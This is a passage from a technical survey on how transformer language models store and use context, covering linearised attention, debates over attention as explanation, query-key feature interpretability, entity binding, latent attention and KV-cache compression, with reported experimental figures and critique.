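oᵢᵀ = [ Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) vⱼᵀ + φ(qᵢ)ᵀ b_KV ] / [ Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) + φ(qᵢ)·b_D ]

where j runs over the input's tokens and the biases b_KV and b_D stand in for N and Z. The map comes from the Performer, a linearised transformer of 2020. It draws m random vectors w from a normal distribution and, with x for a suitably scaled query or key, uses the features

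exp(w·x − ‖x‖²/2) / √m

On average, the dot product of a query's features with a key's features then equals the exponential of their score. The error depends heavily on the length of the vectors. With a single feature, the standard deviation relative to the true value is √(exp(‖q + k‖²) − 1). If the query and key are the same vector of length 2, the score is 4 and the standard deviation is about 3,000 times the true value. With 256 features, it is still about 190 times the true value.

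The experiment compared the logits of GPT-2 with the prompt, GPT-2 without it, and the converted GPT-2 without it. Removing the prompt changed GPT-2's logits by 16.56%. With the converted model's biases in place, the logits differed from the prompted model's by 9.17%. The conversion therefore removed 45% of the error.

Three samples of generated text accompany these figures. In one, the prompt was "Bill Gates was born at Seattle, Washington" and the input was "He is the CEO of". The prompted model and the converted model both named Microsoft, while the model without the prompt named a cryptocurrency exchange. In the other two samples, the converted model placed an unnamed city in California after a prompt about Los Angeles, and after a prompt about Steve Jobs it said an unnamed person had founded the company behind the iPhone.

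The biases clearly carry some of the prompt's content, but the evidence is limited. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is very small by current standards. Chen and colleagues do not say how many prompts the logit figures cover and did not measure accuracy on any task. GPT-2 also lacks the relative positions that their theorem assumes, and they do not explain how they dealt with this. Their printed formula needs a correction for softmax models that do use rotary positions. It applies the rotation after φ, but these models rotate queries and keys before exponentiating, so the rotation belongs inside φ.

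The experiment also does not test whether a fixed-size summary can replace a long cache. The prompts are single sentences of about ten tokens, which take up about 1,280 numbers in each head's cache. A matrix with more than 20 random features is larger than that cache. The remaining error comes from a poor approximation of the exponential rather than a lack of space.

Chen and colleagues write that the approximate conversion may not be good enough for real applications, and suggest using it as a starting point for fine-tuning. They expect better feature maps to improve it, especially since the method only has to approximate attention to the prompt.

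### Linearising pretrained models

Better feature maps have since been tested on a much harder task, *linearising* a pretrained model. This means replacing the model's softmax attention with linearised attention, then training it briefly to recover its abilities. Linearising would be a way to get a fast model with little additional training. It also shows how much of what a softmax model does with its context can be done with a matrix of fixed size.

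Random features do badly in this role too. *Flexformer* (2026) reports that putting them into RoBERTa, a pretrained model with 125 million parameters, severely reduces its performance on several language-understanding tasks, even after fine-tuning on each task. Two learned feature maps, Hedgehog and Flexformer's own, recover nearly all of RoBERTa's performance. But the inputs in these tasks are mostly single sentences or pairs of sentences, so the matrix doesn't have to hold much.

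Hedgehog, from 2024, learns a map made of exponentials:

φ(x) = [exp(Wx + b), exp(−Wx − b)]

The method trains W and b so that the linearised head's normalised scores match those of the softmax head, then fine-tunes the model's original weights. According to *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* (Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues, 2025), the aim was to reproduce two properties of softmax scores that earlier maps lacked: they are concentrated on a few tokens, and they always rise with the dot product of query and key.

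*Low-Rank Linearizing of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Arora and colleagues, 2024) extended linearisation to models with up to 405 billion parameters. Its method, LoLCATs, trains each linear attention layer to match the output of the softmax layer it replaces, then adjusts the model's original weights with low-rank updates. It keeps softmax attention for the most recent tokens and uses the matrix only for older ones.

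When Benfeghoul and colleagues switched off the two parts in turn, the results no longer looked like a success for the matrix. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on six standard tests, mostly of common sense and general knowledge. The team converted the first two models itself, with a window of 64 tokens, and took the third from the published LoLCATs checkpoints.

| Active attention | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
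|---|---|---|---|
| Original softmax attention | 68.3 | 71.3 | 73.0 |
| Window and matrix | 65.5 | 67.6 | 71.1 |
| Window only | 65.6 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| Matrix only | 34.8 | 33.6 | 34.0 |
| None | 34.4 | 34.2 | 33.9 |

Nearly all of the benefit of attention came from the window. With the matrix alone, the models scored about the same as with no attention at all. The gap between the converted models and the originals also varied by task, which the averages don't show. The converted models stayed within about a point of the originals on questions about everyday physical situations, but lost between 8 and 15 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge.

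These results don't show that the matrix was too small, because its score also depended on how it was trained. Benfeghoul and colleagues retrained Mistral's matrix with the same feature map but different objectives, and tested it alone before any fine-tuning. It scored 35.4% when trained to match the softmax output together with the window, and 47.2% when trained to match the full output by itself. In the joint training, the window was evidently good enough that the matrix had little to learn. The team then switched the window off at random during training, which made the models use their matrices while keeping most of the original performance. Even so, 47.2% is far below the original 68.3%. The Llama models recovered less, and the team knew of no successful conversion of them to linear attention alone.

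Other methods keep some complete softmax layers. *Lizard* (2025) reports 65.1% on MMLU with half of the original softmax layers kept, compared with 66.6% for the original model. *Stuck on "A"* (2026) describes a conversion on a much smaller budget of one rented graphics card and tens of millions of training tokens. It replaces 21 of the 28 softmax layers in Qwen3-0.6B with Kimi Delta Attention and keeps the other seven, yet still calls the conversion lossy. It also offers a test that separates lost knowledge from what it calls "interface injury", so a low score after conversion does not always mean the information is gone.

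Training the original weights makes all these results harder to interpret, because a model might learn to use its context differently. Kuzina, Whatmough and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2026), in *The Key to Going Linear*, therefore froze the pretrained model and trained only the parts that replaced attention. They compared ordinary linearised attention, a version with forget gates, and a gated delta rule. The gated delta rule consistently came closest to the original attention.

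They explain this with an approximation that relates softmax attention to updates of a matrix. The delta rule from the previous section can also be written as

Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. If the key has length one and β = 1, the bracket removes whatever the matrix held in the direction of the new key and leaves the perpendicular directions alone. A forget gate shrinks old content without regard to the new key.

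Softmax attention has a similar selective effect. When a new token arrives and receives the normalised score aₜ(q), the head's output for a query q changes to

oₜ(q) = (1 − aₜ(q)) oₜ₋₁(q) + aₜ(q) vₜ

In the two-token example with perpendicular keys, a query equal to the second key gives the second token a weight of 0.73, so 27% of the earlier output remains. For a query equal to the first key, 73% remains. The new token therefore displaces old content mainly for queries that resemble its key. Correcting the matrix before writing to it improves recall in models trained from scratch, and also makes the matrix imitate softmax more closely.

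The delta rule alone did not close the gap, so Kuzina and colleagues added a window of recent tokens, permanent access to the first tokens of the text, short convolutions, and a small cache that keeps a fixed number of selected tokens. With these additions, models of up to 32 billion parameters did better on MMLU than earlier conversions of this kind and matched more complicated caching methods at finding information in long texts. The whole store still has a fixed size, so a fixed-size summary can preserve much of what a softmax model does. But part of that summary consists of individual keys and values, so a researcher who examined only the matrix would miss what the model reads from them.

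## What attention scores contribute

Stored keys and values do not include the queries, which determine what a head retrieves from them. The better-supported view, from later interpretability research, is that a layer uses attention scores to choose an operation and to compare one token with another. Earlier research often read the scores as a list of the words behind a prediction, an interpretation that did not hold up well.

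### The dispute over attention as explanation

Before transformers became standard, many language models read a text with a recurrent network and combined the results in a single attention step. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether the normalised scores in such models show which words caused a prediction. The main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. The attention step averaged these vectors, using the scores as weights, and the model used the average to decide, for example, whether a film review was positive.

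If attention scores explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace compared them with the gradient of the output and with the change in the output when a word is removed. On film reviews, the rank correlations were about 0.37 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement. On newsgroup posts, they were around 0.1.

Different scores should also lead to a different prediction, but often they did not. In one negative review, most of the weight appeared to fall on the word "waste", but randomly shuffling the scores changed the output by a median of only 0.006. A search for scores that differed as much as possible from the originals while preserving the prediction found a set that favoured "was" instead.

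Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network was responsible, because it mixes information from different words before the attention step. If every vector already describes the whole review, changing the attention weights has little effect on the weighted average. With a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

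Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the scores come from a trained part of the model, so replacing them with arbitrary numbers means testing a different model. They also argued that the search had too much freedom, because it started afresh for every review and could adjust one weight per token, or 179 weights for the average film review, to preserve a single number.

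The first test was whether the models needed attention at all. Giving all words equal weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 0.902 to 0.879 on film reviews and from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. Attention made so little difference on the news articles that rearranging its scores there could not have shown much either way.

Next, they trained one alternative model per dataset to make the same predictions as the original with scores as different as possible. This worked, although the scores differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately. Finally, they used both sets of scores to weight the words in a simple model that processes each word in isolation. In recognising diabetes from hospital notes, this model reached an F1 score of 0.753 with the original scores, 0.503 with the alternative ones and 0.404 with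 equal weights. The original scores evidently contained information about which words mattered, and the alternative scores lacked much of it. On a similar task about anaemia, however, the two sets did equally well.

The dispute led mainly to a distinction between faithful and plausible explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that very different scores can accompany the same predictions, so the scores are not the one faithful account of how a model decides, but they can still be one plausible explanation among several. How easily alternative scores arise also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports an attempt to train models with different scores but the same predictions for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The method failed to produce different scores on these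 tasks.

### Adding the size of the values

These experiments mostly concerned recurrent networks. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues studied BERT, a transformer that attends in both directions. They pointed out that a head's output is a sum of terms αf(x), where α is the normalised score and f(x) is the token's value multiplied by the output matrix. A token with a high score contributes little if f(x) is short, so they measured the length of αf(x) instead of α alone.

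Earlier studies had found that BERT attends heavily to the separator token that marks the end of each passage, but that altering this attention hardly affects its predictions. On 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's transformed value vector, f(x), was short where its attention scores were high (rank correlation −0.69), so the separator contributed almost nothing to the output despite those scores. BERT also reduced the influence of common words by giving them shorter f(x) vectors, while the scores were practically unrelated to word frequency. In a German-English translation model, the vector lengths matched words between the two languages more accurately than the scores did.

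The correction is only partial, since a length has no direction, and two long terms that point in opposite directions still cancel.

Scores can also fail to distinguish success from failure in current language models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined models told not to use a certain word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average share of attention of 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it did not. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. The paper treats attention as a routing signal, which does not directly measure what information the model uses. These figures are averages over all heads, so they would hide any differences between heads.

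### A code across the heads

Such a pattern is the subject of Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*. The output of an attention layer is a sum over heads and over tokens. One usually adds up the tokens within each head first. Schug and colleagues added up the heads first, which for the token at position i gives

outputᵢ = Σⱼ [ Σₕ aₕᵢⱼ Mₕ ] xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the vector of token j, aₕᵢⱼ is head h's score for tokens i and j (normalised in softmax attention), and Mₕ is the product of that head's value and output matrices. The bracketed expression is a matrix that the layer applies to xⱼ. Every Mₕ is fixed after training, so the scores alone determine the mixture of these matrices for a given pair of tokens.

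Suppose a layer has two heads. M₁ leaves a vector unchanged, M₂ swaps its two components, and token j has the vector (2, 0). The token contributes (2, 0) if its scores are 1 and 0, and (0, 2) if they are 0 and 1. The list of scores across the heads is therefore a code that selects the operation applied to the token's vector. In this description, an attention layer is a *hypernetwork*, a network that generates the weights of another network.

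Schug and colleagues built tasks from reusable parts to test whether trained models use the code in this way. One family consisted of logical functions on numbers between 0 and 1, with the minimum as "and", the maximum as "or" and 1 − x as "not". Each function combined several terms. The model's context contained examples of a function's inputs and outputs, and the model had to calculate the output for a new input. Some combinations of terms never occurred in training, although each term did.

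The other family imitated Raven's matrices, an intelligence test that asks people to complete a three-by-three grid of panels. Each panel had four integers, each of which followed one of eight rules from panel to panel, such as addition or a steady progression. The researchers held out a quarter of the rule combinations from training and shuffled the order of the integers by column, so the model also had to work out which integers belonged together. With enough training data and parameters, softmax and linear attention both solved about 80% of the problems with held-out combinations.

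The team then recorded the final token's attention score for itself in each head. The codes made up of these scores clustered by the terms or rules in use. A linear probe trained on the codes could also identify the terms and rules in combinations the model had never seen, and for the grids it did especially well in the later layers. Addition and subtraction had very similar codes.

A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information it finds, so Schug and colleagues also changed the architecture. A layer with one head has only one matrix Mₕ, which the score can scale but cannot mix with others, and single-head models did noticeably worse on unseen combinations. The researchers also strengthened the mechanism by adding a non-linear function between the value and output matrices and normalising the scores across heads. The resulting layer, HYLA, did better than softmax or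 linear attention when more of the logical functions were held out, and better on the grids when data or model size was limited. In a language model with 50 million parameters, it beat linear attention and came close to softmax. These interventions support the hypothesis, but the experiments did not replace the code inside a trained model to test whether it would switch to another rule. The models were also trained from scratch, and large pretrained models may be organised differently.

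The result is compatible with a key-value matrix. Linear attention computes a double sum over tokens and heads, and both orders of summing give exactly the same output. Summing over tokens first gives a matrix for each head, and summing over heads first gives an operation for each pair of tokens. HYLA cannot be written with such a matrix because it applies a non-linear function to a quantity that depends on both the query and the key, as softmax attention does with its exponential.

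Which scores the team examined also matters, because in linear attention without a normaliser, a token's score with itself depends only on that token's own query and key. If the rule can be inferred from this score, an earlier layer must already have extracted the rule from the examples' keys and values.

### Scores as a hidden layer

Lu and Yang (2026), in *HyperMLP*, offer another reading. An attention head has the form of a two-layer network, like the feed-forward memories of Geva and colleagues, except that it builds both weight matrices from the context. With the context's token vectors as the rows of X, they are

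W₁ = W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ and W₂ = X W_V W_Oᵀ

The raw scores xW₁ are then the activations of a hidden layer that has one unit for each token and grows with the text.

If scores are hidden activations, they need not be probabilities. Lu and Yang replaced the softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest. The language-modelling loss was 3.048, compared with 3.047 for softmax, when both models used the usual position encoding and a short convolution. In this version a head selects tokens, because those with negative scores drop out. Lu and Yang write that linear attention "collapses" this selection, because without such a function every token always contributes.

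Their theory also predicts that shrinking the query and key matrices, which limits what a head can take into account when choosing tokens, should hurt a model less than shrinking the value and output matrices, which limits what the head can write. Their experiments gave mixed results. With softmax attention, the loss was lower after they shrank the query and key matrices (3.104) than after they shrank the value and output matrices (3.138), as predicted. With the function that removes negative scores, the order was reversed (3.176 and 3.132).

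### Very large entries in queries and keys

Damaging queries and keys provides strong evidence that they matter for using a context. In many language models, a few components of the queries and keys are far larger than the others. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (Jin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) calls a component massive if its size, measured over all tokens, is more than five times the average for its head. It reports such components in similar places across heads, but no comparable pattern in the values. The massive components occurred in models with rotary positions, mainly among the components that rotate slowly, and were absent from GPT-2 and other models without rotary positions.

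The researchers then replaced the largest entries in the queries and keys with an average while the model processed the prompt, but not while it generated the answer. Some tasks required information from the prompt, such as a passkey hidden in meaningless text. Others required facts from training, such as whether a city is in a certain country. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the change.

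| Task | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey, shortest prompts | 100 → 2 | 100 → 9 | 100 → 9 |
| School mathematics | 81.3 → 15.1 | 76.9 → 4.0 | 86.6 → 16.1 |
| Film reviews | 94.7 → 1.8 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 96.8 → 6.5 |
| Facts about cities | 99.7 → 76.4 | 99.4 → 88.2 | 97.7 → 81.5 |
| Facts about art | 84.0 → 68.0 | 93.5 → 64.0 | 96.0 → 69.5 |

Replacing small entries instead made almost no difference. The two kinds of task gave very different results, but those for film reviews need cautious interpretation. A model that guessed whether a review was positive or negative would be right about half the time, so an accuracy of 1.8% suggests that the model was no longer giving usable answers. Llama 3's output for these reviews also became highly repetitive. Recall of trained knowledge suffered too. If half the city questions have the answer "yes", Gemma's 76.4% is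 only about halfway between guessing and its original score. The damaged models also kept some access to the prompt, because a model must read a question from its context even when the answer comes from training.

Another experiment by the team avoids some of these problems. They put a false statement before a question, for example stating that New York now belonged to the United Kingdom and then asking whether it was still a city in the United States. The intact Llama and Qwen models answered correctly about half the time. Disrupting the large entries clearly improved their accuracy, presumably because the false statement had less influence, whereas general damage to a model would not normally improve its answers.

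Compression experiments suggest the same conclusion. When Jin and colleagues stored Llama 3 8B at lower numerical precision, methods that protect large entries preserved its performance, while a method that does not protect them reduced its accuracy on mathematical tasks to about three quarters of the original.

But a model can retrieve information from its context without relying on these large entries. A method called DroPE removes the rotary positions from a trained model and then briefly retrains it. Disrupting the largest entries reduced passkey retrieval from 100% to zero in ordinary Llama 2 7B, but in the DroPE version it stayed at 60%. That test used only 20 prompts, and the DroPE model still depended on the entries for other tasks. Disrupting them reduced its accuracy on film reviews from 30% to 15%, and setting all the massive components to zero made it much worse at predicting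 text, though the original model worsened far more. The large entries therefore seem to develop when models train with rotary positions, and they are not a general requirement for using a context.

The absence of large entries in the values does not show that contextual information is in the queries and keys. The size of an entry does not measure how much information it contains, and the key-value matrix is built from keys as well as values. In the two-token example, the matrix is [[2, 0], [0, 3]]. If the query (1, 0) loses its large entry, it becomes (0, 0) and the output is zero, although both values are still in the matrix. If the two keys lose theirs before the head writes them, the matrix itself is zero, so the output is also zero. Jin and colleagues disrupted queries and keys together, so their main results do not show whether retrieval or storage failed.

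### Why a head reads a particular token

A score is a single number, which doesn't reveal what the query and the key had in common. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method at Anthropic for breaking it down. They start with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few *features*. Each feature is a direction that tends to have a recognisable meaning, such as "first name". Suppose the stream at the query's position is Σₘ aₘfₘ and the stream at the key's position is Σₙ bₙfₙ, where the f are features and a and b are their strengths. Without the scaling by √d, the raw score is then

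Σₘ Σₙ aₘbₙ (fₘᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K fₙ)

Each term pairs one query feature with one key feature, except for the terms that account for biases and for whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features made the head attend to the token.

Anthropic's earlier method for tracing a model's computations took attention patterns as given. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the trace showed only that the name had come from the earlier "Sally". The new method showed that the heads attended to the earlier "Sally" both because it was a name and because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from the earlier "Sally", but only where the selected heads computed their scores. The values in those heads were unchanged, yet the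 model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts.

In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads attended to an option because it carried a feature for correct answers. The researchers could change the model's choice by suppressing this feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one.

When Kamath and colleagues asked a model whether the colour of a banana is yellow, one group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and another group did so if they did not. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to recall the right colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear sign of this.

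In this prompt, "banana" comes before the colour, so its keys and values are identical whether the next words are "is yellow" or "is red". These keys and values, and any key-value matrix built from them, therefore contain no information about which answer the model will give. The model compares the colour with "banana" when it computes the attention score.

The method explains raw attention scores but not the full attention pattern. The softmax weights each token's score relative to the others, so a head may attend to one token mainly because the others scored low. Kamath and colleagues have to look for such cases by hand. They also had to alter between 3% and 10% of the heads to change the model's behaviour in the "Sally" example, and suspect that other heads compensate when some stop attending.

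Related methods suggest that a small number of features often accounts for a score. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that interactions between query and key features are quite sparse, and gives an example in which one pair is much stronger than the rest. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) use no autoencoder. They average the outer products of queries with keys that share a chosen property, subtract the average for keys that do not, and find the main directions of the difference. In small heads trained for the purpose, swapping two keys' components along these directions moved all the attention from one token to the other. The method recovers the right number of directions only if the head has enough dimensions to keep the properties separate, and a researcher has to choose the property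 in advance.

### Selection and storage

These results are consistent with the claim that a model keeps its context in keys and values. A language model can use attention scores to select and compare what it has stored, but it discards them after use. It does not need earlier scores to produce the next token, so they are not where it stores its context.

The clearest evidence for this division comes from experiments that change only the queries. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "grand" when asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small). When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the features for "opposite" in the queries of the relevant heads, the model gave synonyms instead. The stored information about "petit" was still available, but the heads no longer turned it into the opposite. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar task, in which a few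 heads route information from one group of words so that the model can map it to the opposite group.

In the banana example, the attention scores do more than select stored information. They produce the result of a comparison, which was not in the key or value of either token. Once the head writes this result to the residual stream, it can enter the keys and values of later layers. A researcher who finds "this statement is false" in a later key-value matrix would have to examine the earlier scores to learn where it came from.

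Analysing a head's attention scores cannot replace analysing its output, or vice versa. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) notes that the features with the greatest effect on a head's output are not necessarily those that determine its score. For example, a head might attend to a token because it is a name, then output the information that the name belongs to an aunt.

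Most of this evidence comes from softmax models. In a linearised head, other stored pairs interfere with retrieval, so explaining one high score may account for only part of what the head returns.

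## How keys and values divide the work

An attention head uses a key only to compute scores and a value only to build its output. Keys therefore serve as addresses and values as contents, whatever the model has learned. As the exchange of Anna's and Ben's cities showed, neither the keys nor the values alone contain the pairing between them. These roles don't determine what information each vector carries. A value might repeat most of what its key contains, or the keys of two documents might differ so little that only the values record what each document says.

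Keys and values have interchangeable roles in the key-value matrix, and only the side on which the query multiplies distinguishes them. In the two-token example, multiplying [[2, 0], [0, 3]] on the left by the second key, (0, 1), returns the second value, (0, 3). Multiplying it on the right by that value returns (0, 9), which is nine times the second key. The matrix could therefore also be used to look up keys by their values, but the model never uses it that way. Any difference in what keys and values contain must come from the trained projections that compute them.

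### Labels and similarity

In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) examined these projections in softmax models that learn to classify text from examples. They began with GPT-2 Large and the prompt "love: bar like: bar eight: foo two: foo one:", in which "bar" labels words of feeling and "foo" labels numbers. The model correctly continued with "foo". For one head in layer 22, they worked out which vocabulary words each vector favoured.

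At the first "bar", the top tokens for the value (after multiplication by the output matrix) included "BAR", "Barron" and "Barrett", while those for the key included "kisses", "goddess" and "love". At the last "foo", the value's top tokens included "foo", and the key's included "three", "two" and "twelve". The value represented the label, and the key represented the word it was attached to. Earlier layers must have copied information about that word to the label's position. The separation was incomplete, because "foo" was also the top token for the keys at both "foo" labels.

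The main experiments used Llama-7B, GPT-J and five collections of sentences, such as financial news and product reviews. Each prompt had four sentences labelled "foo" or "bar" and a fifth to classify. Yu and Ananiadou found six heads in each model that pushed it towards "foo" and six that pushed it towards "bar". Switching off the six heads for the correct label reduced average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%, while switching off the six for the wrong label raised it to 99.3%. These heads seem to promote particular labels, so the drop in accuracy doesn't mean that the model had lost the information in the examples.

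Yu and Ananiadou then swapped the labels in the prompt, which changed the right answer from "foo" to "bar". Attention to the "foo" labels in the "foo" heads fell by 22% in Llama and 43% in GPT-J, and attention to the "bar" labels in the "bar" heads rose by 91% and 86%. The label information in the values changed in no consistent direction. They concluded that the value and output matrices extract labels, while queries and keys measure how similar the new sentence is to each example.

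However, exchanging the labels also moved "foo" from the last two examples to the first two, because the two examples that matched the new sentence always came last. Tests in the same study show that reversing the order of the examples shifts attention in the same direction, so similarity may explain only part of the change. The roles of keys and values also differed between heads. When "foo" was the right answer, Llama's "bar" heads attended more to the "foo" labels but still pushed towards "bar". Their value and output matrices responded strongly to "bar" and hardly at all to "foo", so the values did much to determine which label these heads favoured.

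### Binding an entity to its attribute

In ordinary text, the two halves of a fact usually belong to different tokens. In "Anna is in Rome", the tokens for Anna and Rome each supply their own key and value. No token starts out with Anna's key and Rome's value, so the model has to link the two.

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2024) proposes that models do this with a tag called a binding ID. The activations at "Anna" and "Rome" contain one ID, and those at "Ben" and "Oslo" contain another. To say where Anna is, the model retrieves the city that has her ID.

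The researchers could observe only the differences between IDs. Adding such a difference to a token's activations should turn one ID into the other. If the account is right, swapping the two cities' IDs should make the model place Anna in Oslo, and also swapping the two people's IDs should put her back in Rome. Their causal experiments supported the account. In another test, they gave both pairs the same ID, which confused the model. They then added new vectors that combined known IDs. They concluded that binding IDs form a subspace, so combinations of IDs can also serve as IDs, and that IDs often transfer between tasks.

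The pairing therefore has its own representation at both tokens, separate from the name and the city. The experiments do not show whether keys or values carry it, because both are computed from the token's activations. But a head can select a city by its ID only if the ID affects that city's key, while the value just has to supply the city.

Later work complicates this account. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui studied the same mechanism in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, using prompts such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M". *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) cites work by Dai and colleagues as part of the evidence that models retrieve an item by its place in the list of pairs. It finds that this positional mechanism becomes unreliable in the middle of the list as the number of pairs grows, and that models supplement it with two others.

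Suppose the context includes "Ann loves pie" and the question is who loves pie. A *lexical* mechanism finds the pair that contains "pie" and returns its other member. A *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer to "Ann" itself. This pointer fails if researchers patch it into a context where "Ann" does not occur. Because the query already specifies the answer, the key has to identify the token as "Ann", so the key and the value carry the same information.

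### One vector for both

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores that shared information only once. Each layer compresses a token's vector into a shorter one, the latent, and computes the keys and values of all heads from it. The exception is an extra part of each key, which the layer computes without the latent and rotates to encode position. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, uses this design. A capable model therefore doesn't need to store the content of keys and values separately, since both can be linear functions of the same numbers.

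S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a model of this type with 114 million parameters and a latent of 128 numbers. They used linear probes to compare the latent with the full residual stream of 512 numbers. The table shows the probes' accuracy at layer 12, in per cent.

| Property | Latent | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the token is a character in the story | 95.5 | 95.5 |
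| Part of speech | 89.1 | 97.5 |
| Which token it is | 73.4 | 96.5 |
| Position, in 16 ranges | 21.7 | 37.2 |

They conclude that the latent represents only content, because probes recover position from it at close to chance. But their accuracy is evidently above the chance level of 6.25%, so the latent retains some information about position. The probes were tested on one model from one training run, on simple stories, and they do not show what information the model uses.

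This model separates content from position. Position reaches the keys but not the values because the designers applied the rotation only to the keys. The results do not show any difference in content between the keys and the values.

### What a smaller cache has to keep

Engineers who want to shrink a KV cache must decide what to preserve of its keys and values. The obvious method, eviction, keeps some of the original pairs and drops the rest. Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*, instead build a short list of pairs that has nearly the same effect on a head as the full list. Attention Matching approximates the prompt's two sums, N in the numerator of the head's output and Z in the divisor, in four steps:

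1. It collects queries that the model is likely to use, mostly by making the model repeat the context.
2. It selects a subset of the original keys, for example those that receive the most attention.
3. It gives each selected key a weight, chosen so that the weighted keys reproduce Z as closely as possible for the collected queries.
4. It replaces the selected keys' values with new ones that come as close as possible to reproducing the prompt's original attention output.

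The weights are necessary because without them a shorter list of keys has too little total influence. For a query of zero, every key contributes 1 to Z, so 1,000 keys give 1,000 and ten unweighted keys give only 10. *Folding Attention Biases into Keys Makes Compacted KV Caches Run on Standard Kernels* (2026) describes a weight as the number of copies of a key that the softmax counts. It also makes the weight part of the key, so a key can record how much of the text it represents as well as where to find it.

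On questions about research papers, Qwen3-4B scored 0.444 with the full cache and 0.104 with no context, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the reference answers. When Attention Matching reduced the cache to 1% of its size, the model scored 0.338. With the best eviction method in the comparison, it scored 0.188 at the same cache size.

In the compacted cache, each key still comes from a single token, while its value may combine information from many. This apparent division of labour follows from the mathematics of the method. Once the keys and weights are fixed, the output is linear in the values, so ordinary least squares finds the best values. The keys are inside an exponential, and Zweiger and colleagues know of no comparable formula for finding the best keys. They also found that keeping the original values and omitting the weights still gave a reasonable approximation. Allowing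 some heads a larger cache than others mattered more than any other part of the method.

Which keys to keep also depends on the values, because a head can lose a key without harm if other keys lead to similar values. According to *The KV-Surgeon* (2026), ranking keys only by how well they reproduce Z ignores the values. Choosing them by the error in the head's output instead, with the rest of the pipeline unchanged, improved results by 1.3 points when the cache was 20 times smaller and by 4.3 points when it was 100 times smaller.

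Compact caches do not need original keys. In *Still*, O'Neill, Sandomirsky and colleagues (2026) trained a small network that reads keys together with their values and produces new versions of both, without weights. It did better than Attention Matching at summarising texts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Keys carry a rotation that values do not, and the network removes it before combining keys. Mixing keys from different positions without this step would confuse position with content, and it made the method unstable.

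### Cartridges and the key swap

In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) replaced the KV cache of a long document with a much smaller one, which they call a cartridge. They froze the model and trained the keys and values in the small cache by gradient descent.

When the cache was trained to predict the document's text, the model could reproduce the document perfectly but answered other questions badly. The researchers instead had the model generate conversations about parts of the document. They then trained the cache so that the model's next-token probabilities in these conversations matched those it gave with the relevant text in its context. On difficult long-document tests, the model did as well with these caches as with the full documents in its context, and the caches used 38.6 times less memory.

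In *Learned Structure in CARTRIDGES*, Diaz (2025) measured what changes during this training. In a cache for Llama 3.2 3B, the values often rotated ten times as much as the keys between checkpoints. The values also came to use more of the available directions, while the number used by the keys hardly changed. Two caches trained on different material ended up with very similar keys but different values.

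Diaz then trained one cache on the medical records of ten fictional patients and another on unrelated material. For the Llama models, the unrelated material was a company's annual report, and for Qwen3 it was a research paper. Each cache had 2,048 entries per layer. He replaced the medical cache's keys with those of the other cache, kept its values, and asked 200 multiple-choice questions about the patients. The table shows the number of correct answers.

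| Model | Own keys | Swapped keys | Correct both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 68 | 34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 | 57 | 28 |
| Qwen3 4B | 71 | 57 | 40 |

He concluded that keys act as stable "routers" that different documents can share, and that most of the compressed content is in the values.

The keys were similar largely because of the experiment's setup. Both caches started from the same text, the Wikipedia article on gradients, and training barely changed the keys, so the new keys were nearly the same as those they replaced. The swap shows that the small changes training makes to the keys matter little, but it doesn't show that documents can share keys in general.

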